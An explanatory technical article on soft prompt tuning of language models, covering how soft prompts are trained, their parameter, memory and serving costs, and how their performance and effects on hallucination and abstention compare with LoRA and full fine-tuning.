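# Soft prompt tuning of language models: cost, performance, and effects on factuality, abstention and other abilities

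## What is a soft prompt, and how is it trained?

A soft prompt is a short sequence of trained vectors placed before the text a language model receives. Training adjusts only these vectors and leaves the model's weights unchanged. The method dates from 2021, when several research groups wanted to adapt one large model to many separate tasks, such as summarising news articles or classifying sentences, using few resources. Some researchers now apply it to reliability. In *Towards Lightweight Reliability*, Siddiqui, Ononto and colleagues (2026) trained 40 vectors for Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, aiming to make it state fewer falsehoods and output "I don't know" instead of guessing.

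### From text to probabilities

A language model computes with numbers, so text must first be converted into numbers. A fixed program splits the text into tokens, which are common words and fragments of rarer ones. The model then looks up each token in a table that holds one vector, called an embedding, for every token in its vocabulary. In Gemma 3 12B, each embedding is a list of 3,840 numbers, so a question of ten tokens becomes ten such lists. The rest of the model processes these vectors the same way whether or not they came from the table, so a vector that matches no token can also be used as input.

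The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each containing an operation called attention, which moves information between positions in the text. *Scaling Down to Scale Up* (Lialin, Deshpande and colleagues, 2023) describes attention as a weighted average. Every position produces three vectors, called a query, a key and a value. The match between one position's query and another position's key sets how heavily the second position's value counts in the average. In models that generate text from left to right, a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. Every later position can therefore draw on a vector at the very front, in every layer.

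At the last position, the model computes a score for each token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. Software picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

Earlier text can greatly change these probabilities without changing the weights. In *Prefix-Tuning*, Li and Liang (2021) give the example of "Obama", which becomes much more probable after "Barack". They reasoned that some context might also steer a model through a whole task, and that this context need not consist of words.

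### Three other ways to adapt a model

Full fine-tuning continues the model's training on examples of a new task and updates every weight, so each task produces another full-size model. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) proposed low-rank adaptation as a lighter substitute. For a weight matrix W₀ with d rows and k columns, LoRA freezes W₀ and trains two thin matrices, B (d rows and r columns) and A (r rows and k columns). The layer then uses W₀ + BA in place of W₀. The rank r can be as small as one or two. B starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the original model. After training, an engineer can add BA into W₀, which leaves the adapted model as fast as the original. A soft prompt can't be merged into the weights this way, and it takes up room in the input whenever it is used.

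Both of these methods change the function that the model computes, whereas a soft prompt changes only the input to that function. *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant, 2021) draws this distinction between prompt tuning and adapters, which are small trained layers inserted into a frozen network.

A written instruction also leaves the function unchanged, and it needs no training. But somebody has to find the right wording, and small differences can change accuracy a lot. *GPT Understands, Too* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) tested how well BERT, a language model from 2018, could fill in the country where a place lies. With the wording "is located in which country or state?", 20% of its answers were correct. Removing "or state" raised this to 31%, and then adding "In" just before the blank raised it to 51%. Programs can search for better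 wordings automatically, but words are discrete, so a program can't shift "country" slightly in the direction that would reduce errors. It can shift a vector this way, using calculus to find the direction.

### One training step

Suppose the training data pair the question "What is the capital of Australia?" with the answer "Canberra". One training step works as follows, in the notation of Lester and colleagues.

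1. The embedding table turns the question's n tokens into a matrix X, with one row per token.
2. The training program places p trainable vectors, the matrix P, before the question. The model's input is now [P; X], with p + n rows.
3. The frozen model processes [P; X] and yields a probability for the desired answer Y. If Y has several tokens, the program supplies the correct earlier ones each time, so that every token of the answer receives its own probability.
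4. A loss function, normally cross-entropy, condenses these probabilities into one number, which is large when the desired answer was improbable.
5. Backpropagation works from the loss back through all the layers to the input. It gives the gradient: for each number in P, the rate at which the loss would change if that number rose slightly. The frozen weights enter into this calculation but stay as they are.
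6. The program moves P a small distance against the gradient: P ← P − η · ∂L/∂P, where L is the loss and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the move.

The next step starts from the new P and uses different examples. In practice, each step averages over a batch. Lester and colleagues used 32 examples per batch, 30,000 steps and a learning rate of 0.3. For Gemma, Siddiqui and colleagues went through their data three times with a learning rate of 0.00003. Such settings do not carry over from one set-up to another.

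Once training ends, P is a small file, and the software puts the same vectors in front of every query. Training a soft prompt requires feeding vectors into the model and getting gradients back, which a chat window or a text-only interface does not allow. Siddiqui and colleagues chose models with published weights for this reason. Step 5 still requires running the whole model forwards and backwards, even though its weights are frozen.

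### Cross-entropy and the KL penalty

The cross-entropy of an answer is the average, over its tokens, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token:

CE(Y) = −(1/m) · [ln p(y₁) + ln p(y₂) + … + ln p(yₘ)]

Here m is the number of tokens in the answer, and each probability is conditional on P, the question and the answer's earlier tokens. The loss covers only the answer's tokens, not the question's. Dividing by m, as Siddiqui and colleagues do, keeps long answers from dominating the loss just because they have more tokens.

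Cross-entropy pushes towards the desired answers and is indifferent to whatever else changes on the way. Many training schemes therefore add a KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It compares the probabilities q that the model gives with the soft prompt attached and the probabilities r that the bare model gives:

KL(q ‖ r) = Σ q(v) · ln [q(v) / r(v)], summed over all tokens v

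The penalty is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree and grows as they diverge. The following invented example reduces the vocabulary to three tokens, including "I", which stands for the beginning of "I don't know".

| | "Sydney" | "Canberra" | "I" | Cross-entropy, target "Canberra" | KL from bare model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare model | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.92 | 0 |
| With soft prompt A | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
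| With soft prompt B | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 3.00 | 1.76 |

Soft prompt A moves probability from the wrong city to the right one and incurs a small penalty. Soft prompt B changes nearly every answer to "I don't know", and its penalty is more than eight times as large.

The training loss is then CE + β · KL, where β is the weight on the KL penalty. With β = 1, soft prompt A lowers the loss from 0.92 to 0.57, so training would move towards it. With β = 3.8, the weight Siddiqui and colleagues set for Gemma on their purely factual training questions, the same soft prompt raises the loss to 1.15. Training would then make a smaller change, because the loss in this example is lowest when "Canberra" has a probability of about 0.52. A KL penalty discourages correct changes as well as harmful ones.

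Siddiqui and colleagues use both facts and "I don't know" as desired answers. They also subtract the cross-entropy of known false answers from the loss, so that training lowers the probability of those answers.

### Three variants from 2021

Several groups arrived at the idea at about the same time. Li and Liang cite earlier work from 2020 by Nishant Subramani and colleagues, who found that a trained vector could make a frozen language model reproduce a chosen sentence. That method needed a separate vector for each sentence, whereas Li and Liang trained one set of vectors for each task.

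Li and Liang's prefix tuning, published in January 2021, places trained vectors in every layer, not only at the input. Each layer can therefore attend to extra earlier positions whose keys and values are trained instead of computed from tokens. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) counts L × n × d trained numbers for L layers, n prefix positions and vectors of length d. Training these numbers directly was unstable, so Li and Liang trained a smaller matrix and a network that expanded it into the full prefix. They discarded the network after training.

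P-tuning followed in March. Liu and colleagues kept the trained vectors at the input but placed them among the words. In the sentence "The capital of Britain is …", trained vectors replace "The capital of" and "is", while "Britain" remains an ordinary embedding. A small auxiliary network produces the vectors during training. Liu and colleagues used it because small steps from a random starting point tend to get stuck in a poor solution, and because the vectors of one prompt ought to depend on each other, which a shared network brings about. After training, they too kept only the vectors. They froze the model's weights in their tests of factual recall, but on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, they trained the model along with the prompt.

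Lester and colleagues then simplified the method to the training step described above and named it prompt tuning. It places p vectors before the input and uses no vectors in later layers, no auxiliary network and no template. Li and Liang had tried input-only vectors on a GPT-2 model with under a billion parameters and found them clearly worse than a full prefix. Lester and colleagues found that prompt tuning's disadvantage relative to full fine-tuning shrank as models grew.

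Prompt tuning has this handicap because it has less control over the model's internal values than prefix tuning does. In a left-to-right model, the soft prompt comes before the question, so the frozen layers compute the same internal values for it every time. Prompt tuning can produce only the values that some input vector would lead to, whereas prefix tuning sets the values in each layer freely. A written instruction is more limited than either, because its input vectors must come from the embedding table. Li and Liang rank the three methods in the same order. Lester and colleagues, who worked with T5, also saw an advantage for prompt tuning. T5 reads the whole input in both directions, so its layers can adapt the soft prompt's internal values to the question, while a prefix stays the same for every question.

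The names of these methods can be misleading. P-Tuning v2, a successor to P-tuning, puts trained vectors in all layers, according to *A Survey on Prompt Tuning* (2025), which makes it a form of prefix tuning. Siddiqui and colleagues describe their method as prompt tuning, but they report 1,157,120 trainable numbers for Gemma and a "prompt hidden size" of 128. Forty vectors of 3,840 numbers each account for only 153,600 of these. The remaining 1,003,520 exactly match the size of a network that narrows from 3,840 to 128, passes through one further layer of 128, and widens back to 3,840. So they almost certainly trained their prompt through an auxiliary network, as in P-tuning, though with all the vectors at the front.

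### Length and starting values

Whoever trains a soft prompt must choose how many vectors to use. More vectors can encode more, but Li and Liang found that results improved only up to about 200 positions for summarising news and about 10 for turning tables into sentences. Longer prefixes fitted the training data better but did slightly worse on new examples, which is the usual sign of overfitting. Lester and colleagues tried lengths from 1 to 150 and saw little gain beyond 20, and their largest model, with 11 billion parameters, did well with a single vector. Siddiqui and colleagues found that 40 vectors worked best on Gemma, while the soft prompt they report for Llama 3.1, a smaller model from Meta, has 128. There seems to be no way to choose the best length without trying several. *A Survey on Prompt Tuning* describes a rough tendency for simple classification to favour short prompts and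 for labelling each word of a text to favour longer ones.

The vectors also need starting values, and the simplest choice is random numbers. Lester and colleagues compared these with the embeddings of common tokens and the embeddings of the words that the model should output, such as the category names in a classification task. They reasoned that a soft prompt acts on the frozen network much as preceding text does, so a word-like vector is a sensible starting point. The output words worked best and random numbers worst, but the differences disappeared at 11 billion parameters. *Pre-train, Prompt, and Predict* (2021), a survey of prompting methods, describes another option, which is to start from a complete written prompt that already works and refine it through training.

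Starting values matter most when there are few training examples. With small training sets, Li and Liang got poor and erratic results from random starting values. Starting from the model's internal values for real words helped considerably, even when the words were irrelevant to the task, such as "elephant" and "divide". Words related to the task, such as "summarization", did slightly better. Whichever words are used, training can move the vectors away from them.

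### Hallucination and abstention

A hallucination is a fluent statement by a language model that is false or that the supplied material does not support. Studies define the term differently. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) use it to mean confident, plausible falsehoods. Siddiqui and colleagues had a second language model grade each answer and told it to count off-topic replies and replies that merely repeat the question as hallucinations too, so their rates include some output that is useless rather than false.

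The training objective described above is part of the cause. Next-token training rewards plausible continuations, and for an arbitrary fact such as a stranger's birthday, many wrong dates are as plausible as the right one. Kalai and colleagues prove, for a simplified setting, that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model with only this training should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors.

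*Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024) defines abstention as the refusal to answer, as in a plain "I don't know". It also recognises partial abstention, in which a reply disclaims knowledge but then offers a guess. Such replies are hard to grade.

A model that abstains on every question never hallucinates, but it is useless. Models that abstain on only some questions are harder to judge. *Why language models hallucinate* (OpenAI, 2025) compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, abstained on 1% of the questions, answered 24% correctly and got 75% wrong. The newer one, gpt-5-thinking-mini, abstained on 52%, answered 22% correctly and got 26% wrong. The newer model made almost two thirds fewer errors but also gave slightly fewer correct answers.

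Abstaining at random would have produced much of the same fall in wrong answers. If software had randomly replaced o4-mini's answers with "I don't know" until it abstained on 52 of every 100 questions, as gpt-5-thinking-mini did, its wrong answers would have fallen from 75 to about 36 with no gain in knowledge or judgement. But only about 12 correct answers would have remained, compared with the 22 that gpt-5-thinking-mini gave.

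## How many parameters does it save, and which costs remain?

A soft prompt of p vectors has p × e parameters, or trained numbers, where e is the length of each vector, also called the embedding width. T5-XXL, the largest T5 model, has 11 billion parameters and an embedding width of 4,096. For a prompt of five vectors, Lester and colleagues count 5 × 4,096 = 20,480 parameters per task, whereas full fine-tuning produces another 11 billion for each task. At two bytes per parameter, a common precision, the soft prompt takes up 41 kilobytes and the fine-tuned model 22 gigabytes.

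This formula does not include the number of layers, so a soft prompt grows much more slowly than the model. LoRA trains r × (d + k) numbers for every weight matrix it adapts. At rank 32, a single matrix with 3,840 rows and 3,840 columns requires 245,760 numbers, compared with 153,600 for 40 soft prompt vectors of the same width. A large model has hundreds of such matrices.

### The count for Gemma

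Siddiqui and colleagues published parameter counts for three ways of adapting Gemma 3 12B. One of them, QLoRA, rounds the model's frozen weights to fewer bits and then applies LoRA. The last two columns below are calculated from their settings, assuming two bytes per number.

| Method | Numbers trained | Numbers to keep | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 12,335,656,560 | 12,335,656,560 | 24.7 GB |
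| QLoRA, rank 32, all linear layers | 148,331,520 | 148,331,520 | 297 MB |
| Soft prompt, 40 vectors | 1,157,120 | 153,600 | 307 KB |

The soft prompt has two different counts because most of its trained numbers almost certainly belong to the auxiliary network, which has no use after training. Counting the biases, which are constants that a layer adds to its outputs, the total of 1,157,120 divides as follows:

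- 40 vectors of 3,840 numbers: 153,600
- a layer from 3,840 to 128, with 128 biases: 491,648
- a layer from 128 to 128, with 128 biases: 16,512
- a layer from 128 to 3,840, with 3,840 biases: 495,360

This layout matches the software that Siddiqui and colleagues used to attach their prompts, Hugging Face's PEFT library. According to the library's documentation page *P-tuning*, the module that produces the vectors consists of an embedding and a small network, and the network exists only outside "inference mode", that is, during training. A forum post, *Trainer is not saving all layers when fine-tuning Llama with P-Tuning*, includes a printout of this module for Llama 3 8B. The module has the same three layers with biases, only wider. The user was worried because the saved file contained the embedding without the network, but going by the documentation, this is expected.

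The number of trainable parameters can be a poor guide to how much must be stored. In *PEFT-Bench*, Belanec, Pecher and colleagues (2025) trained 100 vectors for Llama 3 8B in two ways. Training them directly used 409,600 trainable parameters, while training them through a large auxiliary network used 53,130,752. Both methods produce 100 vectors of the same width, so the finished prompts are the same size.

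Correcting the figure for Gemma favours the soft prompt, because the 40 vectors worth keeping are about 0.0012% of the model, not the 0.009% that Siddiqui and colleagues report. Rank 32 on all linear layers is a generous setting for LoRA, but even at rank 1 the same layers would need about 4.6 million parameters, 30 times as many as the 40 vectors contain.

### What training still costs

During training, the memory of the graphics processor (GPU) has to hold all the model's weights, including any frozen ones. It also has to hold the gradients and the optimiser's records for the parameters being trained. According to Lialin and colleagues, with Adam, a widely used optimiser, these gradients and records take three extra bytes for every byte of trained parameters. Finally, the memory has to hold the activations, the intermediate results of each layer, which backpropagation needs as it works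 back to the input.

For Gemma at two bytes per number, full fine-tuning takes 24.7 GB for the weights and 74 GB for gradients and records. LoRA and soft prompt tuning both freeze the weights, which removes almost all of the 74 GB. LoRA's rank-32 matrices and their records need about 1.2 GB, while the soft prompt with its auxiliary network needs about 9 MB. Switching from LoRA to a soft prompt therefore saves roughly 1.2 GB, but both methods still need the 24.7 GB of frozen weights. Rounding those weights to four bits per number, as QLoRA does, can save far more, because they would then take up 6.2 GB.

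Training fewer parameters does not shrink the activations. Their size grows with the number of positions the model processes at once, and a soft prompt adds p positions to every training example in every layer.

Lialin and colleagues measured these costs on T5 models. The table gives their results for the 11-billion-parameter version, with speeds relative to full fine-tuning.

| Method | Training memory | Training speed | Speed in use |
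|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 104.9 GB | 100% | 100% |
| Prompt tuning | 30.2 GB | 210% | 64% |
| LoRA, two matrices per attention operation | 28.9 GB | 217% | 81%, or 100% once merged |

Both lighter methods needed less than a third of the memory, and LoRA needed slightly less than prompt tuning. Compacter, another method in the comparison, trained 0.3 million numbers compared with LoRA's 20 million, but saved only another 0.3 GB. Lialin and colleagues conclude that beyond a certain point, training fewer parameters saves little memory, because the weights and activations take up most of it. Their version of prompt tuning trained 70.8 million numbers, far more than a normal soft prompt has, but at four bytes per number these and their records would account for only about 1 GB of the 30 GB used.

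The doubled training speed comes largely from a difference in hardware. Full fine-tuning needed two 80 GB GPUs, while prompt tuning fitted on one 40 GB GPU. On the 3-billion-parameter T5, prompt tuning was exactly as fast as full fine-tuning, but it cut memory use from 32.9 to 8.9 GB, slightly below LoRA's 9.6 GB.

*PEFT-Bench* has a less favourable result on a newer model, Llama 3 8B. Belanec and colleagues convert each method's costs into penalty factors, and reversing their formula gives about 42 GB of training memory for prompt tuning and 28 GB for LoRA, although LoRA trained 36 times as many parameters. Part of the difference may be temporary, because memory use jumped during roughly the first 1,000 steps of prompt tuning and then settled, and their memory figure is an average of each run's maximum. They suspect that adding the vectors directly to the input causes the jumps, but they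 did not test this. Together, the two studies give little reason to choose a soft prompt over LoRA to save training memory.

Prompt tuning reduces computation less than memory, because backpropagation still runs through every layer. Freezing the weights removes only the calculation of their gradients, which is roughly a third of the arithmetic in a normal training step. LoRA has the same advantage. Prompt tuning also tends to need more steps, and it converged slowly in the experiments by Lialin and colleagues.

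The loss that Siddiqui and colleagues use adds computation to training. For each question in the part of their data that contains known falsehoods, the model has to process three answers: the true one, the false one and "I don't know". The KL penalty also requires the model's probabilities without the soft prompt, which means running the model a second time or storing its output beforehand. Searching for good settings adds more computation, because each prompt length or network size they tried required a new training run and a second language model to grade the resulting answers.

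### What each query costs

A soft prompt takes up p positions in the model's context, the limited amount of input it can process at once, and the model has to process them in addition to the user's text. A model performs about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each position, a multiplication and an addition, so 100 vectors on Llama 3 8B add about 100 × 2 × 8 billion, or 1.6 trillion, operations. The penalty factor in *PEFT-Bench* implies the same figure. Without the soft prompt, the model needed about 5 trillion operations per query in that benchmark, so the soft prompt added about a third.

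This matters more for short queries. Gemma's 40 vectors lengthen a ten-token question fivefold, to 50 positions, but add only 2% to a 2,000-token document.

Serving software for a left-to-right model can avoid part of this work by computing the soft prompt's unchanging keys and values once and storing them. Prefix tuning supplies keys and values directly, and its extra computation in *PEFT-Bench* was too small to appear in the rounded figures. The model still has to compare each later token's query vector with p additional keys in every layer that attends to the whole input, and the stored keys and values take up memory.

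A merged LoRA has no such cost. Unmerged, LoRA slowed T5 down as well, though less than prompt tuning did.

A written instruction also takes up positions, so whether a soft prompt takes more compute to run depends on the length of each. Siddiqui and colleagues tested the instruction "Reply 'I don't know' if you don't know the answer", which is much shorter than 40 tokens and therefore takes less compute than their 40-vector soft prompt. The dsoft prompt would take less compute than several pages of instructions and worked examples. The overview in Hugging Face's *Parameter efficient fine-tuning methods* recommends soft prompts partly because training can replace a written prompt that already works with something shorter.

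### Many prompts on one model

The small file is most useful to someone who runs many tasks at once. Suppose an article to summarise, a review to classify and a factual question arrive together. The software builds a separate input matrix [P; X] for each, with that task's soft prompt as P, and sends all three through the same frozen weights as one batch. Lester and colleagues contrast this with full fine-tuning, where each query would have to go to a different model in a separate batch. They also use batching to combine several soft prompts trained for the same task, which gives differing predictions from a single model.

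Full fine-tuning for 100 tasks on Gemma would require storing 2.5 terabytes of weights. Soft prompts would require one frozen 24.7 GB copy of the model plus 31 MB for all 100 prompts, and rank-32 LoRA would require the same copy plus about 30 GB for 100 sets of matrices. LoRA can share a model between tasks only while its matrices remain unmerged, because merging ties the weights to one task. An operator with a single busy task would probably merge the LoRA matrices to get full speed. For hundreds of rarely used tasks, soft prompts take much less storage than LoRA and need no special calculation inside the layers.

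### Adoption and software support

Soft prompts are rare among publicly shared models. In *Efficiency vs. Alignment*, Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues (2025) collected data on 834,963 models from Hugging Face and could read the configuration files of 49,982 that were adapted with PEFT. Of these, 48,007 used LoRA, 640 used prompt tuning, 608 used prefix tuning and 448 used P-tuning. The three soft-prompt methods together made up 3.4%.

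Hugging Face's *Beyond LoRA* (2026) found a similar pattern more recently. It examined 20,834 model descriptions that mention exactly one such method, and 98.4% of them mention LoRA. Both counts cover what people upload and describe, not how often anyone runs it, and companies may use soft prompts that they never publish. However, the gap is too wide for these limitations to explain much of it.

LoRA may be popular because it works better, but Hugging Face points out that its popularity is also self-reinforcing, since the best-known method attracts the most tutorials and the best software support. Taraghi and colleagues, for example, left prefix tuning out of their experiments because the PEFT library did not support it for some of their models.

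Support is weakest in the software that runs finished models. Version 0.9.0 of vLLM, a widely used open-source program for this purpose, accepted soft prompts through a dedicated request type that specified the prompt's file and number of vectors. By June 2026, according to Hugging Face, vLLM could load only LoRA adapters. The PEFT library can convert some other adapters into LoRA form, but a soft prompt has no weight update to convert.

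There is a workaround, because vLLM also accepts ready-made input vectors. vLLM's *Prompt Embedding Inputs* describes two ways to send them, once the operator has switched the feature on:

- In the Completions interface, the sender converts the whole input into vectors. For a soft prompt, this means looking up the question's embeddings, placing the trained vectors in front and sending the complete matrix. The sender therefore needs a copy of the model's embedding table.
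- In the Chat Completions interface, vectors and ordinary text can stand side by side in a message, and the server joins them. But the server also adds the markers that a chat model expects around each message, so a soft prompt trained at the very front of the input may end up behind some of them.

Both routes are less convenient than a named adapter that stays on the server, because the vectors must be sent with every request. Gemma's 40 vectors take up about 410 kilobytes in vLLM's text encoding, compared with a few dozen bytes for a short question. vLLM's documentation also warns that vectors of the wrong shape can crash the program and advises operators to enable the feature only for trusted users. A company could still offer a soft prompt to the public by having its own server attach the vectors to each question.

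Under this arrangement, a single batch can mix requests that supply vectors with requests that supply text. AWS's *Prompt embeddings on Neuron*, which documents vLLM on Amazon's AI chips, explains that vLLM keeps the supplied vectors with each request and records which positions in a batch hold ordinary tokens. It schedules requests with vectors by length, as it does text requests. NVIDIA's *Prompt Embeddings* describes a similar feature in NVIDIA's own serving software, intended for uses such as keeping the text of sensitive prompts off the server. Both features require control over the server or an operator who allows vectors as input, so a text-only service can neither train nor run a soft prompt.

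## Does it perform as well as full fine-tuning or LoRA?

Prompt tuning matched full fine-tuning on an 11-billion-parameter model in the best-known test of the method, from 2021. It did worse than full fine-tuning on smaller models, and it gains less from extra training data than full fine-tuning or LoRA does. In a broad comparison from 2025, it performed much worse than LoRA, but poor training settings probably explain much of the gap.

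### The 2021 result on T5

Lester and colleagues compared prompt tuning with full fine-tuning on SuperGLUE, a set of eight English tasks such as answering yes-or-no questions about a passage, deciding whether one statement follows from another, and working out which noun a pronoun refers to. They tested five sizes of T5: Small (77 million parameters), Base (248 million), Large (783 million), XL (about 3 billion) and XXL (11 billion). For each task and size, they trained a prompt of 100 vectors in each of three runs.

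They fully fine-tuned a separate model for each task as a simple baseline, and one model on all eight tasks together as a more competitive one. They put similar effort into finding good settings for prompt tuning (40 trial runs) and single-task fine-tuning (37).

Full fine-tuning scored higher on the smaller models, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. At 11 billion parameters, prompt tuning matched even the model trained on all eight tasks. Five prompts trained for each task at that size averaged 90.5 points out of 100, and picking the best prompt for each task raised the average only to 91.0, so the result did not depend on a lucky run.

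Some of the test conditions suited prompt tuning. Six of the eight tasks have fewer than 10,000 training examples, and one has only 250. Most of the answers are a single label, such as "true" or "false". Lester and colleagues also decided when to stop training using the same development data on which they reported scores, which probably makes the scores slightly too high. The experiment is good evidence that a soft prompt can match full fine-tuning on a large model when answers are short and training data is limited, but they did not test long answers or large training sets.

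The smaller models also needed the right prompt length and starting values, but these choices hardly mattered at 11 billion parameters. Prompts longer than 100 vectors slightly hurt the larger models' performance.

### Models that never produced a valid answer

The frozen model's earlier training also mattered. T5 originally learned to fill gaps in text. Special markers replaced some of the words in its input, and it had to output the missing words, each group preceded by its marker. T5 had therefore never seen text without markers, and every output it had learned to produce began with one. Full fine-tuning easily removes this tendency by changing the weights, but a soft prompt has to counteract it without changing them.

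Lester and colleagues therefore trained T5 to continue ordinary text before freezing it. This took up to 100,000 more steps, a tenth as many as the original training, but a single adapted model could then be used for every task.

Without the extra training, prompt tuning worked well on only two of the five model sizes, Small and XXL. Base, Large and XL did worse than Small, although larger models usually do better. On many tasks, these three models never learned to output a valid label and scored 0%. They copied pieces of the input or produced nothing at all. The three runs at each size gave similar scores, so chance does not explain the failures. Putting a marker in front of the desired answers, to make them look more like T5's original training data, barely helped.

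Current chat models learn from ordinary text, so they should not have this problem. But the experiment shows that prompt tuning can fail completely on a model that full fine-tuning could easily adapt.

### How much each method gains from more data

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *When Scaling Meets LLM Finetuning*, tested prompt tuning, LoRA and full fine-tuning on tasks with longer answers. They trained their own left-to-right models with 1 to 16 billion parameters, then adapted them to translate from English into German or Chinese and to summarise news in four languages. By default, their soft prompts had 100 vectors and their LoRA matrices had rank 4.

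They found that one formula described the results well:

L = A / (Xᵅ · Dᵝ) + E

L is the error on test data, X is the number of parameters in the model, and D is the number of training examples. A, α, β and E are constants fitted separately for each method and task. E is the error that would remain however large the model and training set became, and the rest shrinks as X and D grow. A method with a larger β gains more from extra examples.

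The table gives the fitted values of β. The percentages, calculated from those values, are how much the reducible part of the error falls with ten times as many examples.

| Task | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | Prompt tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 0.15 (29%) | 0.081 (17%) | 0.051 (11%) |
| English to Chinese | 0.14 (28%) | 0.025 (6%) | 0.015 (3%) |
| Summarising news | 0.087 (18%) | 0.030 (7%) | 0.025 (6%) |

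Full fine-tuning gained the most from more data on every task, and prompt tuning gained the least. Prompt tuning benefited far more from a larger model than from a larger training set. In German translation, a model ten times the size would cut the reducible part of the error by about 60%, compared with 11% for ten times the data. Lengthening the prompt from 50 vectors to 600 would cut it by less than 1%.

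Since LoRA gains more from each extra example, it overtakes prompt tuning once the training set is large enough. The crossover point varied greatly between tasks, so there is no general figure for it. For German translation, where prompt tuning and LoRA have the same fitted value of E, Zhang and colleagues give the crossover as D = H · X^γ, with H = 1.6 × 10⁻⁹ and γ = 1.5. Because γ is rounded to one decimal place, the crossover for a 1-billion-parameter model could be anywhere from about 18,000 to 140,000 examples.

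The direction of the effect is clearer. With γ at 1.5, doubling the model's size moves the crossover to about 2.8 times as many examples, so prompt tuning stays competitive up to larger datasets on larger models. This agrees with the T5 results.

The crossovers with full fine-tuning are less certain. Zhang and colleagues trained soft prompts and LoRA on at most 100,000 examples, but full fine-tuning on at least 100,000, and at least a million for Chinese, so comparing them at the same amount of data relies mostly on extrapolating the fitted curves. The curves also predicted the 16-billion-parameter model's Chinese results badly, which Zhang and colleagues attribute partly to having few model sizes to fit and to that model's unstable pre-training.

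### Instability and slow training

Soft prompts are difficult to train. *A Survey on Prompt Tuning* reports that training depends heavily on the learning rate and gives inconsistent results from different starting values. Zhang and colleagues found that longer prompts made training less stable, whereas LoRA was more reliable.

LoRA can fail too, but it seems to leave more room for error. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) tests LoRA at twelve learning rates on math problems, using Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model. At the smaller of two batch sizes, accuracy stayed at about 48% to 49% while the learning rate rose roughly thirtyfold, then fell to 5% at the highest rate. Someone who picks a plausible rate for LoRA without a search has a fair chance of choosing one in that stable range.

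The best learning rates also differ between methods. After a search on their 1-billion-parameter model, Zhang and colleagues chose 0.3 for prompt tuning, 0.01 for LoRA and 0.001 for full fine-tuning. A rate that suits LoRA may therefore be far too low for a soft prompt. *Adapting LLM Judges to Observed Human Annotation Policy through Soft Prompt Tuning* (2026) uses a rate of 0.03 to train 32-vector prompts that get a model to grade text as human annotators do.

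Training can also be slow, especially for long prompts. Lester and colleagues timed it on BoolQ, the SuperGLUE task with yes-or-no questions, using 16 Google TPU chips. With the 11-billion-parameter T5, a one-vector prompt took about 21 minutes to come within 1% of its usual final score, and a 100-vector prompt took nearly four hours. The one-vector prompt also did well at this size, so most of the extra training time improved the score only slightly.

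Larger models may need fewer training iterations. *Optimizing Soft Prompt Tuning via Structural Evolution* (2026) reports how many iterations it took to tune a soft prompt until the model solved all of a set of training problems from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics questions. An existing method took 118 iterations on Gemma 2B and 7 on Qwen1.5 14B. Adding a term to the loss reduced these to 62 and 4. But the two models differ in more than size, and solving the training problems does not show that a prompt works on new ones.

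### Results on newer models

Belanec and colleagues ran the broadest recent comparison, adapting Llama 3 8B Instruct, a chat model from 2024, to 27 datasets covering language understanding, general knowledge, mathematics and programming. The table gives the plain average of the 27 scores for the unadapted model and five of the seven methods they tested. The averages they report differ from these by up to four points. BitFit trains only the model's bias terms.

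| Method | Numbers trained | Average score | Datasets with a lower score than the unadapted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 56.6 | – |
| Prompt tuning | 409,600 | 50.2 | 21 of 27 |
| P-tuning | 53,130,752 | 54.7 | 12 of 27 |
| Prefix tuning | 34,177,536 | 41.9 | 20 of 27 |
| BitFit | 163,840 | 74.9 | 5 of 27 |
| LoRA | 14,680,064 | 77.9 | 3 of 27 |

LoRA beat prompt tuning by almost 28 points. More surprisingly, all three soft-prompt methods scored lower on average than the unadapted model. A soft prompt that had no effect would have scored higher, so training must have gone wrong on many of the datasets. The small number of trainable parameters can't be the main reason, because BitFit trained fewer than half as many as prompt tuning and did nearly as well as LoRA.

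Belanec and colleagues probably put soft prompts at a serious disadvantage by using the same learning rate, 0.00005, for every method. Lester and colleagues used 0.3 for prompt tuning, as did Zhang and colleagues. That is 6,000 times higher, although the rates are not directly comparable because the optimisers differ. But even when Zhang and colleagues used the same optimiser for prompt tuning and LoRA, they chose a rate for prompt tuning that was 30 times as high.

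Belanec and colleagues acknowledge that soft prompts would probably need settings chosen separately for each dataset. They also found that some trained prompts made the model give the same label every time. P-tuning was especially erratic. It scored 85.7 on one test of whether a statement follows from another, but 0 on a similar test with much less training data. The benchmark therefore realistically shows how soft prompts perform when trained with standard settings, but not how well they could perform after a proper search for better ones.

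On GSM8K, however, every method in the comparison made the model worse. The unadapted model scored 79.2%, compared with 73.6% after prompt tuning and 69.1% after LoRA. Belanec and colleagues suggest that training on example solutions may be the wrong approach for long reasoning, and that reinforcement learning might work better. Prompt tuning may have lowered the score less than LoRA simply because it changed the model less.

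Hugging Face's *PEFT method comparison* also uses mathematics, training models on worked solutions and testing them on GSM8K. Unlike Belanec and colleagues, Hugging Face starts from a model that has not been trained to follow instructions, so the model has more to gain from the examples. Llama 3.2 3B scored 48.1% with ordinary LoRA and 53.2% with a variant that scales the added matrices differently. This one setting made a five-point difference even for LoRA, the most familiar method, and Hugging Face warns that its settings may favour some methods. Small differences in such rankings therefore mean little, but a gap of 28 points still needs an explanation.

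### How close LoRA comes to full fine-tuning

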